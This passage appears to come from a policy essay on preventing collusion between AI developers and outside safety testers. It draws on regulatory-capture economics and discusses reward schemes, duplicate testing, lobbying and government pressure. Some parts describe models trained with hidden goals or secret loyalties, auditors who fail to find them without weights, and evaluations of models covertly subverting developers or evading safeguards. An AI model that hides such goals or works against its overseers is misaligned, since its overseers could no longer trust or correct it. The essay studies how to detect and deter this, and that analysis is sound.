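Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. He said the company told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

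Balesni said that OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' open letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the letter also says that when Wang accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told an executive, and that the three talked to board members and senior managers about their outside contacts.

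The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers can't prove the company's motives. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, but with a narrower scope than METR wanted.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from talking to testers. An employee who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may avoid all of them. If this lowered the chance of detecting the hidden hospital-network transcripts from 20% to 10%, the reward needed would go back up from $7 million to $13.5 million.

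Developers have a legitimate interest in stopping leaks, but vague rules help neither them nor their staff. A regulator could require each developer to state in writing, before an inspection begins, what employees may discuss with testers and whom to ask when unsure. It could also let testers interview employees in private, as METR has proposed, and require the developer to tell the regulator, in confidence, why it dismissed anyone who had taken part.

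## Dividing testing and decision powers among several bodies

Even with a complete log, a regulator with one tester depends on that tester to recognise and report a danger. It can reduce this dependence by having two testers check the same thing, splitting the work among several testers, or having one body test and another decide on the release. To conceal the hospital-network flaw, the developer would have to win over different parties under each design.

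| Design | Whom the developer must win over | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two testers check the same thing | Every tester that found the flaw | A second chance of finding it |
| Each tester checks a part | Only the tester that covers the part with the flaw | More expertise on each part |
| One body tests, another decides | Either one, since the tester can hide the evidence and the decider can ignore it | The tester can object if the decider ignores its evidence |

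### Giving each tester part of the evidence

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) shows that splitting tasks among several self-interested regulators can limit their power to make harmful deals with a firm. Each regulator observes a different piece of information about the firm. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) explains that "Chinese walls" between the regulators keep each from knowing what the others know, which makes it harder to strike an efficient bargain with the firm.

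Suppose tester A checks whether a model can write attack code, and tester B checks whether its safety filter blocks requests for such code. Proof of only one flaw costs the developer $20 million, because a good filter partly makes up for a dangerous model, and a weak filter matters less on a harmless model. Proof of both flaws leads to the full three-month delay, which costs the developer $100 million.

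A single tester with both proofs would need the usual reward of $20 million.

If A and B hold one proof each and can't share what they have found, A doesn't know how much its silence is worth to the developer. A's proof costs the developer $20 million if B has found nothing, but $80 million if B is about to report the leaky filter. The largest favour A can be sure of getting costs the developer $20 million and is worth $4 million to A. A reward just above $4 million is therefore enough to get A to report its proof, and the same is true for B. The regulator pays about $8 million for the two proofs instead of $20 million.

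The saving arises because the two proofs together harm the developer more than the sum of their separate harms. If each flaw cost the developer $50 million regardless of the other, each tester would need $10 million and the total would again be $20 million.

Laffont and Martimort find that their result holds when the firm's preferences or the timing change, as long as the regulators make only safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever its characteristics. A bolder tester might take more risk. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B has found the leaky filter, it could demand a favour costing $80 million and report its proof if the developer refused. It would expect to gain $5.2 million, more than the $4 million reward. An expected penalty of about $1.3 million for each refused demand would remove this incentive.

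Collusion is harder to prevent when the developer makes the offers and knows what both testers have found, as may happen in AI testing. If the regulator paid each tester a reward of $4 million, the developer could silence both for a little over $40 million and avoid a loss of $100 million. Even if the regulator paid enough to prevent that deal, the developer would spend up to $80 million to hide A's proof when B reported, a favour worth $16 million to A. To prevent every such deal, the regulator would have to pay each tester $16 million when both find proof, for a total of $32 million, which is more than a single tester would need.

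Dividing the evidence is therefore cheaper only if the developer doesn't learn the findings in time to bargain over them. The testers also shouldn't compare results before they report to the regulator. They could still publish their disagreements after they report, as the AI Evaluator Forum wants.

### Sending a second tester to check the first

When Congress created the Federal Trade Commission in 1914, it gave the agency a competition mandate very close to part of the Department of Justice's. The stated reason was that the department had too much work. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, point out that a specialised bureau inside the department would have solved that problem. They suggest that the overlap may have served to limit each agency's discretion by making them compete.

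A second inspector helps most if it is honest. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares an internal auditor, who costs nothing but may collude with the manager, with an external auditor, who is expensive but never colludes. Sending the external auditor only in randomly chosen cases limits the expense while leaving the manager and the internal auditor unsure whether they will be caught colluding.

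In AI testing, an embedded tester could act as the internal auditor and a government team as the external one. Suppose the government team rechecks one in five empty reports, at $3 million per recheck, and finds hidden evidence in half of the cases where it exists. The resulting 10% chance of detection, together with the earlier fines, lowers the reward for the hospital-network transcripts to $13.5 million. The regulator saves an average of $325,000 per inspection on rewards but spends about $570,000 on rechecks. For a release where a month's delay costs $833 million, it would save about $1.1 million on rewards, which is more than the rechecks would cost.

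Kofman and Lawarrée also find that the harshest possible punishment for the manager is undesirable, because it raises the bribe he may offer the auditor. If the regulator fined the developer $50 million for having a dangerous model, on top of the $100 million cost of the delay, the developer would have $150 million at stake and the reward would have to rise to $30 million. A fine for hiding evidence avoids this problem.

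### Making each tester gain by exposing the other

The regulator may have no tester it knows to be honest. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) studies two supervisors who could both collude. If their reports differ, the one who told the truth can prove it, so the principal rewards that supervisor and punishes the other. If the reports agree, both get only the normal wage.

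The agent now has to bribe both testers, so it can offer each at most half of what it would save. In the hospital-network case, it can spend up to $50 million on each tester, which buys favours worth $10 million to that tester. Suppose the regulator sets the reward at $11 million and the penalty at $12 million. The table shows what each tester gains or loses on top of its fee, in millions of dollars.

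| | B reports the evidence | B hides it |
|---|---|---|
| A reports the evidence | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +11, B: 10 − 12 = −2 |
| A hides it | A: 10 − 12 = −2, B: +11 | A: +10, B: +10 |

A and B are each better off reporting, whatever the other does. They would both prefer to hide the evidence together, but neither can trust the other to do so. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects confess although they would both do better if both stayed silent.

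If both testers report, the regulator pays no reward, but it pays a second fee of $2 million per inspection. A single tester's reward costs only $1 million per inspection on average, so the second tester costs more than it saves. For a month's delay worth $833 million, a single tester's reward averages about $8.3 million, so the second tester is much cheaper. However, the promised reward and the penalty would each have to exceed about $83 million. Kofman and Lawarrée note that a penalty need not be money and can range from loss of face to prison. In the hospital-network case, a ban from future work could cost the tester $18 million in future profit, which might be enough to deter it, but this is far short of $83 million.

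The scheme also assumes that both supervisors always learn the truth, but AI testers often won't. If each tester independently has a 50% chance of finding proof in a dangerous model, both will find it 25% of the time and only one will find it 50% of the time. If their reports differ, one tester may have honestly missed the proof, so the regulator should punish a tester only if records show that it had the evidence. If the developer knows that only one tester has found the flaw, it can spend the full $100 million on that tester, and the reward needed rises back to $20 million.

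But two testers have a 75% chance of finding the flaw, compared with 50% for one. If one model in ten is dangerous and each proof of danger would prevent $500 million of harm, the second tester adds an expected $12.5 million of benefit per inspection, over six times its fee. So in AI testing, catching flaws that an honest tester missed is a stronger reason for duplicate tests than preventing collusion. The benefit shrinks if both teams use the same methods and tend to miss the same flaws.

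### Using the second tester only sometimes

To save money, the principal might send a second supervisor only after some of the first one's empty reports. Kofman and Lawarrée show that raising the penalty does not make up for the lower chance of a check. If the supervisors never know whether they are first or second, they can settle into a pattern in which both always take the bribe. Even an infinite penalty then has no effect, because neither expects anyone to expose the bribe.

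Always telling the second supervisor that it is second doesn't work either. If it knows the first supervisor has lied, it can collect a reward for exposing the lie, so it demands a bribe at least as large as the reward. The agent can afford this because the first supervisor expects the second to be bribed too, and so will accept a very small bribe.

The solution is to tell the second supervisor its position only some of the time, without letting the agent know when. A supervisor that knows it is second demands more than the agent can profitably pay after bribing the first, so the first supervisor faces a real risk of exposure.

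In the hospital-network case, suppose the regulator sends a second tester after half of all empty reports and, half the time, tells that tester it is the second. By the paper's formulas, a reward of just over $16 million and a penalty of $44 million would prevent collusion if the tests never missed anything. The second tester would cost about $1 million per inspection instead of $2 million. But a small non-profit could not pay $44 million, so the savings on fees would depend on a penalty the regulator might be unable to collect.

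### What division costs

Kofman and Lawarrée think the cost of doubling the supervisors explains why such schemes are rare. In AI testing, the developer's engineers also have to answer two sets of questions, and qualified testers are scarce. Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, find a similar difficulty in poorer countries, where the same conditions that make separating powers more valuable as a defence against corruption also make it more expensive to set up.

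Dividing responsibility can also make each tester less careful. In the earlier example, a careful search costs $0.5 million more than a cursory one and raises the chance of finding proof by four percentage points. With a $16 million reward, the extra work is worth $0.64 million to a lone tester. If two testers share the reward whenever both find the flaw, and the other finds it half the time, the extra work is worth only $0.48 million, so neither will do it. The regulator would have to raise the reward to about $16.7 million or pay each tester separately.

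Several inspectors may make rival demands on a firm. Hiriart and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny in which officials set their bribes independently, and the total becomes excessive. An AI developer could face the same problem if several testers each threatened to hold up a release unless the developer granted them a favour.

Even honest regulators can interfere with each other's work. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that dividing power between two regulators reduces both efficiency and the firm's information rent. But it also makes renegotiation harder, which helps a government that has trouble keeping its promises. If two bodies had to approve any cut in the three-month delay, a developer could rely less on negotiating it down to one month, so it would have more reason to prevent the flaw.

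Finally, the testers may collude with each other. Kofman and Lawarrée warn that the principal must stop the two supervisors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if they play the game repeatedly. They think preventing communication is a reasonable condition for a government with many supervisors to choose from, but AI testers are few and know one another. Two testers could stage a disagreement and share the proceeds. If the reward were $11 million and the penalty only $9 million, one tester could hide the evidence and take the penalty while the other exposed it and collected the reward, leaving them $2 million to share. The regulator should therefore set the penalty higher than the reward.

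Developers can also test each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. A developer has a reason to expose flaws in a competitor's models, but it may hold back if that competitor will soon publish a report on the developer's models. Testing released models also comes too late to stop a dangerous release.

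### Whether OpenAI's assessors check one another

OpenAI's first phase of embedded assessments mostly gives each tester a separate task. The four tasks below come from OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz and ITPro report it.

| Assessor | Task | Closest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | METR, on training and detection |
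| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then a separate assessment of its monitoring | Apollo Research, on both subjects |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after training | Apollo Research, which also uses OpenAI's test results |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | METR, if both study the same run |

Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that models do not engage in it in demanding tests, that they have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. METR could come across evidence on the first claim in the training run and on the last in its monitoring assessment. But the published descriptions don't mention Apollo and METR examining the same models or records, or any assessor repeating another's tests.

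The monitoring assessment, to which OpenAI has preliminarily agreed, comes closest to a second check. It would return to a subject that METR and Redwood Research reviewed in the summer, so METR could find out whether OpenAI's repairs worked. However, METR would be following up its own work, and the two organisations carried out the summer review jointly, so neither checked the other.

The assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. A flaw like the one in the hospital-network case, which concerns what a model can do for a customer, falls outside them. OpenAI has used other testers for such questions, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside assessments of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking, among other risks. This division makes sense when few testers have expertise in more than one field. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists strategic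 deception, scheming and sabotage as its subjects for GPT-5.6 Sol, and few other organisations could have done that work as well.

OpenAI could add a real second check without repeating every test. It could let METR rerun a few of Apollo Research's tests, chosen at random after Apollo had filed its results, and let Apollo do the same for METR. Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for giving the assessors very different amounts of time and access. Those differences would also weaken a cross-check, because a tester with less access might fail to reproduce a genuine finding.

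### Who can test and who can stop a release

Public bodies could provide a check that the developer doesn't choose. The British and American institutes and the European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, have very different powers.

| Body | Who tests | Who decides on release | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff, often with partners | The developer | No, it relies on voluntary agreements |
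| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Its own staff, often with partners | The developer | No, it relies on voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | Its own staff or experts whom the Commission appoints | The developer, but the Commission can later restrict or withdraw the model | Yes, and the Commission can impose fines |

The British and American institutes can find a danger but can't stop a release. Developers have nevertheless given both institutes access to the same model. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies, OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and with private testers, including METR and Apollo Research, to provide "an additional layer of validation for key risks". It gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A developer that wanted to hide a flaw might have to win over several organisations,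 two of them answerable to different governments, but only if they had all tested for that flaw.

The AI Office is closer to the regulator in the theory. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release, so the Commission might not use these powers until customers already have the model. The powers also let the same institution test a model and decide whether to act. Using outside experts would divide those tasks if the experts could put their findings on record before the Commission decided what to do.

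The British institute's technical skill and the Commission's legal powers would complement each other. If the institute passed its findings to the AI Office, the developer would face a tester it could not replace and a decision-maker that could limit its European sales. But the developer would have more to lose from the institute's findings, and so more reason to offer favours to the institute's staff or to refuse the institute access next time. The arrangement would work better if the Commission used its own power to demand access and invited the institute's specialists to take part.

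### Keeping accident investigation separate

In aviation, one body can oversee safety before accidents and another investigate them afterward. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets and enforces safety rules, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and recommends changes that it can't impose. Canada's Department of Transport once set standards, ran airports and air traffic control, licensed airlines and crews, and investigated accidents in the same system. According to Hiriart and colleagues, growing concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate Canadian Aviation Safety Board.

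Separation avoids the awkwardness of a monitor investigating its own mistakes, and in their model it also makes collusion harder. A firm can take costly precautions, and a monitor may check them before an accident, after one, or both. Larger hidden payments waste a larger share of their value. Suppose a $10 million favour wastes $4 million, while two favours of $5 million waste $1 million each. A monitor that deals with the firm both before and after an accident can spread the payments out and, in this example, halve the waste. If a different body investigates accidents, the firm and the first monitor can't spread payments in the same way, and the investigator might discover their deal.

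Hiriart and colleagues find that separating compliance oversight from accident investigation makes collusion cheaper to prevent, so it is worth investigating accidents more often. They question the US Department of Energy's decision to combine two nuclear waste offices, one that mainly oversaw compliance with safety standards and one that mainly investigated accidents.

AI testing has no equivalent of an independent accident board. METR spent six days on site helping to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to Mother Jones, and is now due to assess OpenAI's training and monitoring. If METR later investigated an incident involving a flaw it had missed, it would be judging its own work as well as OpenAI's. A different organisation should lead that investigation, with a legal right to OpenAI's records and METR's test logs. METR's staff could explain what they had tested but would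 have no say in the conclusions.

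## Accounting for pressure on the regulator itself

Every scheme so far depends on a regulator that acts on the evidence it receives. Suppose the tester reports the hospital-network transcripts and collects its $20 million, but an official at the agency then decides that the transcripts don't justify a delay. The official may be right, but the developer had $100 million at stake in that decision and may have won over the official instead of the tester.

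### Why small groups with large stakes organise

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries obtain regulation from politicians in return for votes, campaign money and jobs. Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in his article. In his account, an industry would usually rather have a barrier against new competitors than a subsidy, because it would have to share the subsidy with them.

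Stigler drew on Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily because each member has more to gain. Suppose a three-month delay costs one developer $100 million and saves 100 million people an average of $2 each. The public has twice as much at stake. But if reaching each person and collecting a contribution costs $3, a campaign would spend $300 million to raise at most $200 million, so nobody starts one, whereas the developer has no such costs.

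Stigler's theory allows that industry sometimes loses, because everyone has a say in politics. In 1976, Sam Peltzman extended the theory to officials who balance the interests of industry and consumers to gain the most political support.

### What each group wants hidden

The model by Laffont and Tirole described earlier, in which Congress relies on an agency to regulate a firm, also includes other interest groups. The firm and these groups can all reward the agency's staff directly, with future jobs, friendship or freedom from public criticism, or indirectly, through politicians with influence over the agency.

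A group's influence depends on its stake, how efficiently it can make transfers to the agency, and whether it wants information hidden. The agency can conceal proof but can't fabricate it, so a group has a reason to buy the agency's help only if it gains from Congress not knowing the truth.

In Laffont and Tirole's example, a factory pollutes its neighbourhood, and Congress doesn't know whether the factory's costs are high or low. An uninformed Congress orders less output from a factory that claims high costs, to discourage low-cost factories from making the same claim.

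| Group | What it wants | What it would pay the agency to hide |
|---|---|---|
| The factory's owners | More profit | Proof that costs are low |
| Local residents | Less output, and so less pollution | Proof that costs are high |
| Customers | More output at a lower price | Nothing |

The owners and the residents want different facts hidden, so their pressures on the agency add up instead of cancelling out. Congress has to reward the agency for proving either kind of fact.

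In AI testing, a developer wants to hide proof of danger. A group that opposes new models might want to hide proof that an alarming score came from a broken test. If the group would spend up to $10 million to do so, then at a transfer efficiency of 0.2 the legislature has to pay $2 million for proof of a broken test, as well as $20 million for proof of danger. People who only want to know whether a model is safe have no reason to pay to hide either kind of proof.

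Advocacy groups can still act as watchdogs. In a companion paper, Laffont and Tirole study regulatory hearings, where these groups get a chance to change a proposed agency rule that favours the industry.

Congress's best response is to reduce the agency's discretion, meaning how far decisions depend on its report. If the residents can organise, Congress narrows the gap between the output it orders when it knows that costs are high and the output it orders when it knows nothing, so that the residents gain less from hiding the proof. But ordering more output when it knows nothing makes cost-cutting more valuable, so Congress gives the factory stronger incentives. Better-organised opponents can therefore leave a low-cost factory with more profit. The effect may reverse if Congress can do without the factory, because it can then refuse to let high-cost factories operate, and a low-cost factory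 gains nothing by posing as one.

In another example, a firm knows which of two groups of customers is cheaper to serve, and the more expensive group may pay it to lie. If the costs differ only slightly, Congress does best to set one price for everyone, because it loses little and nobody can gain from the lie. An AI law could similarly set the same test period for two models of nearly equal risk, so that neither developer would gain by getting the agency to rank its model as safer. The greater the difference in risk, the greater the loss from a uniform period.

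### How a group's power can hurt it

Suppose a law makes every new model wait four weeks before release but lets the agency waive some of those weeks if it reports no evidence of danger. Each waived week is worth $20 million to the developer. The public also gains from an earlier release, but each additional week waived adds less because it leaves less time to catch flaws. The first waived week is worth an average of $1 million to the public, the second $700,000, the third $400,000 and the fourth $100,000.

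The legislature has to reward the agency for reporting danger, and the reward has to grow with the value of the waiver. If the agency finds proof in 5% of inspections and the transfer efficiency is k, each waived week adds k times $1 million to the expected cost. The legislature allows another week only if the public gains more than this added cost.

| Transfer efficiency (k) | Expected cost of each waived week | Weeks the legislature lets the agency waive | Value to a developer with a clean report |
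|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $50,000 | 4 | $80 million |
| 0.2 | $200,000 | 3 | $60 million |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | 2 | $40 million |

A developer that finds better ways to reward the agency, raising k from 0.05 to 0.5, therefore loses $40 million per release without ever paying a bribe.

This happens only if the legislature notices the influence and is free to respond. A developer with as much influence over the legislature could keep all four weeks. Laffont and Tirole acknowledge that a Congress serving only the public is an oversimplification, since interest groups influence its members too. They suggest that the model's "agency" could also stand for a government agency and the congressional committee that oversees it, with the rest of Congress as the principal.

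### How well the evidence supports the theory

In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) surveyed the theory and the evidence, including studies of officials who move to industry and of different ways to select regulators. He called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter write that this was still broadly correct some years later, though becoming less so.

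Stigler's own tests were weak. He found that American states set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so competed more with trucks, and he attributed this to the railways' influence. But states with long freight routes may have had fewer people, and so less reason to worry about heavy trucks. He also found that larger occupations tended to get licensing laws earlier, but called this result "not robust". His claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the industry also fits poorly with the deregulation of airlines and trucking a few years later, and with environmental laws that industry opposed.

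The prediction that officials value future jobs in industry has better support. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used payroll data on 23 million American federal employees, who face restrictions on later jobs once their base salary passes a threshold. An unusually large number earned just below it, which suggests that they were protecting their chance to move to industry. The effect was concentrated in agencies with broad powers, little supervision by elected officials and frequent dealings with high-paying industries, where 32% of regulators responded to the incentive. The study shows that officials value these jobs, but not that they regulate more leniently to get them. The studies of patent examiners and credit analysts described earlier come closer to showing such leniency, while the study of securities lawyers mostly points the other way.

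Later research has undermined some famous claims of regulatory capture. Historians often blame established broadcasters for the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to open more frequencies in 1927, but Moss and Carpenter report that the evidence for this is "essentially zero" and that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish weak capture, which makes a regulation less useful, from strong capture, which makes it harmful on balance. If an AI testing law prevents $500 million of harm at a cost of $200 million, and developers' influence wastes $100 million of the benefit, the law still has a net benefit of $200 million. Repealing it would make sense only if the waste exceeded $300 million and nobody could reduce it. They suspect that strong capture is rare, and that firms now press for weaker rules more often than for barriers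 against competitors.

### Lobbying and election spending on AI

OpenAI spent $1.53 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* reports that OpenAI's topics included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and mechanisms for overseeing AI safety, so the company was lobbying on the kind of rules that govern testing.

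These sums are tiny compared with the money at stake. If a month's delay costs OpenAI $833 million, as estimated earlier, its lobbying for the quarter would pay for itself if it brought one release forward by two hours. That could mean that influence is cheap, or that lobbying achieves little. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the filings don't show which side a company took on each provision or whether it changed a decision.

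Much more money went into the November elections, and it came from both sides. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wants stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First more than $63 million.

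Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, and Public First's won 10 of 17. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, so its success rate is weak evidence of its influence. A donor who supports a candidate who is sure to win may be hoping for access after the election. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of direct spending by AI funding groups went to contested general-election races.

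The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. He lost a congressional primary in June even though Public First spent $15 million for him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. His defeat may still have worried other lawmakers. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Sacha Haworth, head of the Tech Oversight Project, an industry critic, said Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety". But Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who also wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

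Each of these activities has an innocent explanation and a self-interested one, and both may be true.

| Activity | Public-interest reading | Capture reading | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on how officials test models | Officials need technical knowledge that developers have | Developers shape tests that they expect to pass | Whether outside experts consider the tests demanding |
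| Supporting a law on auditing | Auditors catch flaws and earn public trust | Audit costs keep out small rivals | Whether the developer accepts auditors it didn't choose |
| Election spending for light national rules | Fifty sets of state rules would slow useful products | One regulator is easier to influence than 50 | Whether the national rules have any force |
| Election spending for stricter rules | Dangerous models need outside checks | The rules burden rivals more than the donor | Whether the rules would force the donor to change |

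A large developer could support laws like the two California passed on auditing in 2026 for either of the reasons in the table. A $2 million audit costs 0.004% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion, but 20% for a start-up that brings in $10 million. This is the kind of barrier against competitors that Stigler described. However, an honest auditor could delay the large developer's release, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, so the developer would take a risk by supporting such a law. The risk is smaller if the law lets developers choose their auditors.

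AI safety advocates are an interest group too, though many of them have no financial stake. In October 2025, two policy writers, Dean Ball and Anton Leicht, urged them to accept a federal law overriding state AI laws in return for federal rules on the most advanced models. Shakeel Hashim argued against this in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He thought abandoning allies who cared about child safety and jobs would confirm critics' view that safety advocates are "in bed with industry". He preferred a narrower trade that would include formal authorisation for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

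In the public-interest reading, these advocates speak for a public too scattered to organise. In the capture reading, a few wealthy donors, some of them invested in Anthropic, promote their own view of which risks matter and pay for the organisations that measure those risks. The overlap between donors and testers described earlier makes the capture reading possible but doesn't establish it. Critics of those donors may also have something to gain, because discrediting a tester weakens the case for acting on its findings.

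Laffont and Tirole's approach suggests judging any of these groups by the information it wants the regulator to have. A safety group that supports publishing evidence against its own warnings, or a developer that supports giving testers' full reports to the state, gives up the chance to benefit from hiding that information.

### When the government is the interested party

A government that buys AI, restricts its release and enforces competition law has interests of its own. In June 2026, the American administration required Anthropic to restrict access to its newest models, then lifted the restrictions. Kommersant, citing the Financial Times, reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 and discussed taking stakes in leading AI companies. The restrictions may have been justified, since PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) attributes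 the action against Anthropic's Fable model to cybersecurity concerns. But they also show how much a developer depends on the executive's goodwill. If the government owned shares in a developer, it would also lose money when its own testers found a flaw.

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman examine a related conflict in a 2026 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. They worry about secret loyalties, in which a developer trains a model to advance somebody's interests whenever it can. A model used across government could leave inconvenient options out of a memo, or overlook intelligence that incriminates the person it was trained to serve.

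They argue that the executive branch has good reason to look for a model that secretly favours its developer or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for one that favours the executive itself. Yet the federal bodies that can test models, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, all belong to the executive. The executive can also put pressure on developers. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and other departments control chip exports and antitrust cases. A developer might even add such a bias without being asked, to win a contract.

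In this case, the official who supervises the testers is also the party with something to hide. A reward for evidence would not help if the executive decided who received it. Dillingham and colleagues therefore propose a technical team under Congress, with a legal right to test both the models the government uses and their commercial versions. The team would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. Until that team exists, they want independent researchers to test the commercial models.

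The essay shows that the executive has the means to ask for a secret loyalty, but gives no example of an administration doing so. Its closest precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. An appeals court called that pressure unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked the right to sue, and did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

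Some capable testers do not answer to the American executive. The British institute and private organisations such as METR already test American models, but they depend on developers' consent and are unlikely to see versions built for classified work.

Finding a secret loyalty would also be hard. Dillingham and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its training data. The team that could only send the model requests failed, and independent researchers with commercial access would have the same limitation. Even the congressional team could miss a loyalty that the developer had added only to a classified version, unless the law also gave the team access to classified systems.

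The essay goes too far in claiming that a developer under pressure could credibly say testers would detect any hidden objective. But detection doesn't have to be certain to deter the developer. If exposure would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business, the expected loss outweighs a $200 million contract once the chance of detection exceeds 20%. At 10%, the developer would still gain on average by complying with the pressure.

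A harder problem is that Congress has interests too. If the president's party controls both chambers, its leaders may not want the team to find anything. If the opposition controls one, its leaders may want a scandal. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that some members of the party have promised technology companies a wave of subpoenas. Members also receive campaign support from people who own AI companies, so a congressional team might look less hard for loyalty to a developer. The team would also have little reason to look for loyalty to the leaders of Congress.

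A congressional team would work better alongside the executive's testers than in place of them, because each has a motive to find what the other might ignore. It would need a director with a fixed term, a budget that the majority can't cut after an unwelcome report, and a duty to give its findings to both parties at once. A second team should reproduce any finding of disloyalty before publication, since a false finding could change the result of an election.

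Even then, the team could only report. An executive that liked a biased model could keep using it until Congress withheld the money. Congress can also reduce what a developer gains from pleasing the executive. Laffont and Tirole suggest that limiting the regulators' authority may be worthwhile where no party is benevolent. If departments had to award AI contracts based on published test scores and give written reasons for refusing an export licence, a developer would gain less by offering a secret loyalty.
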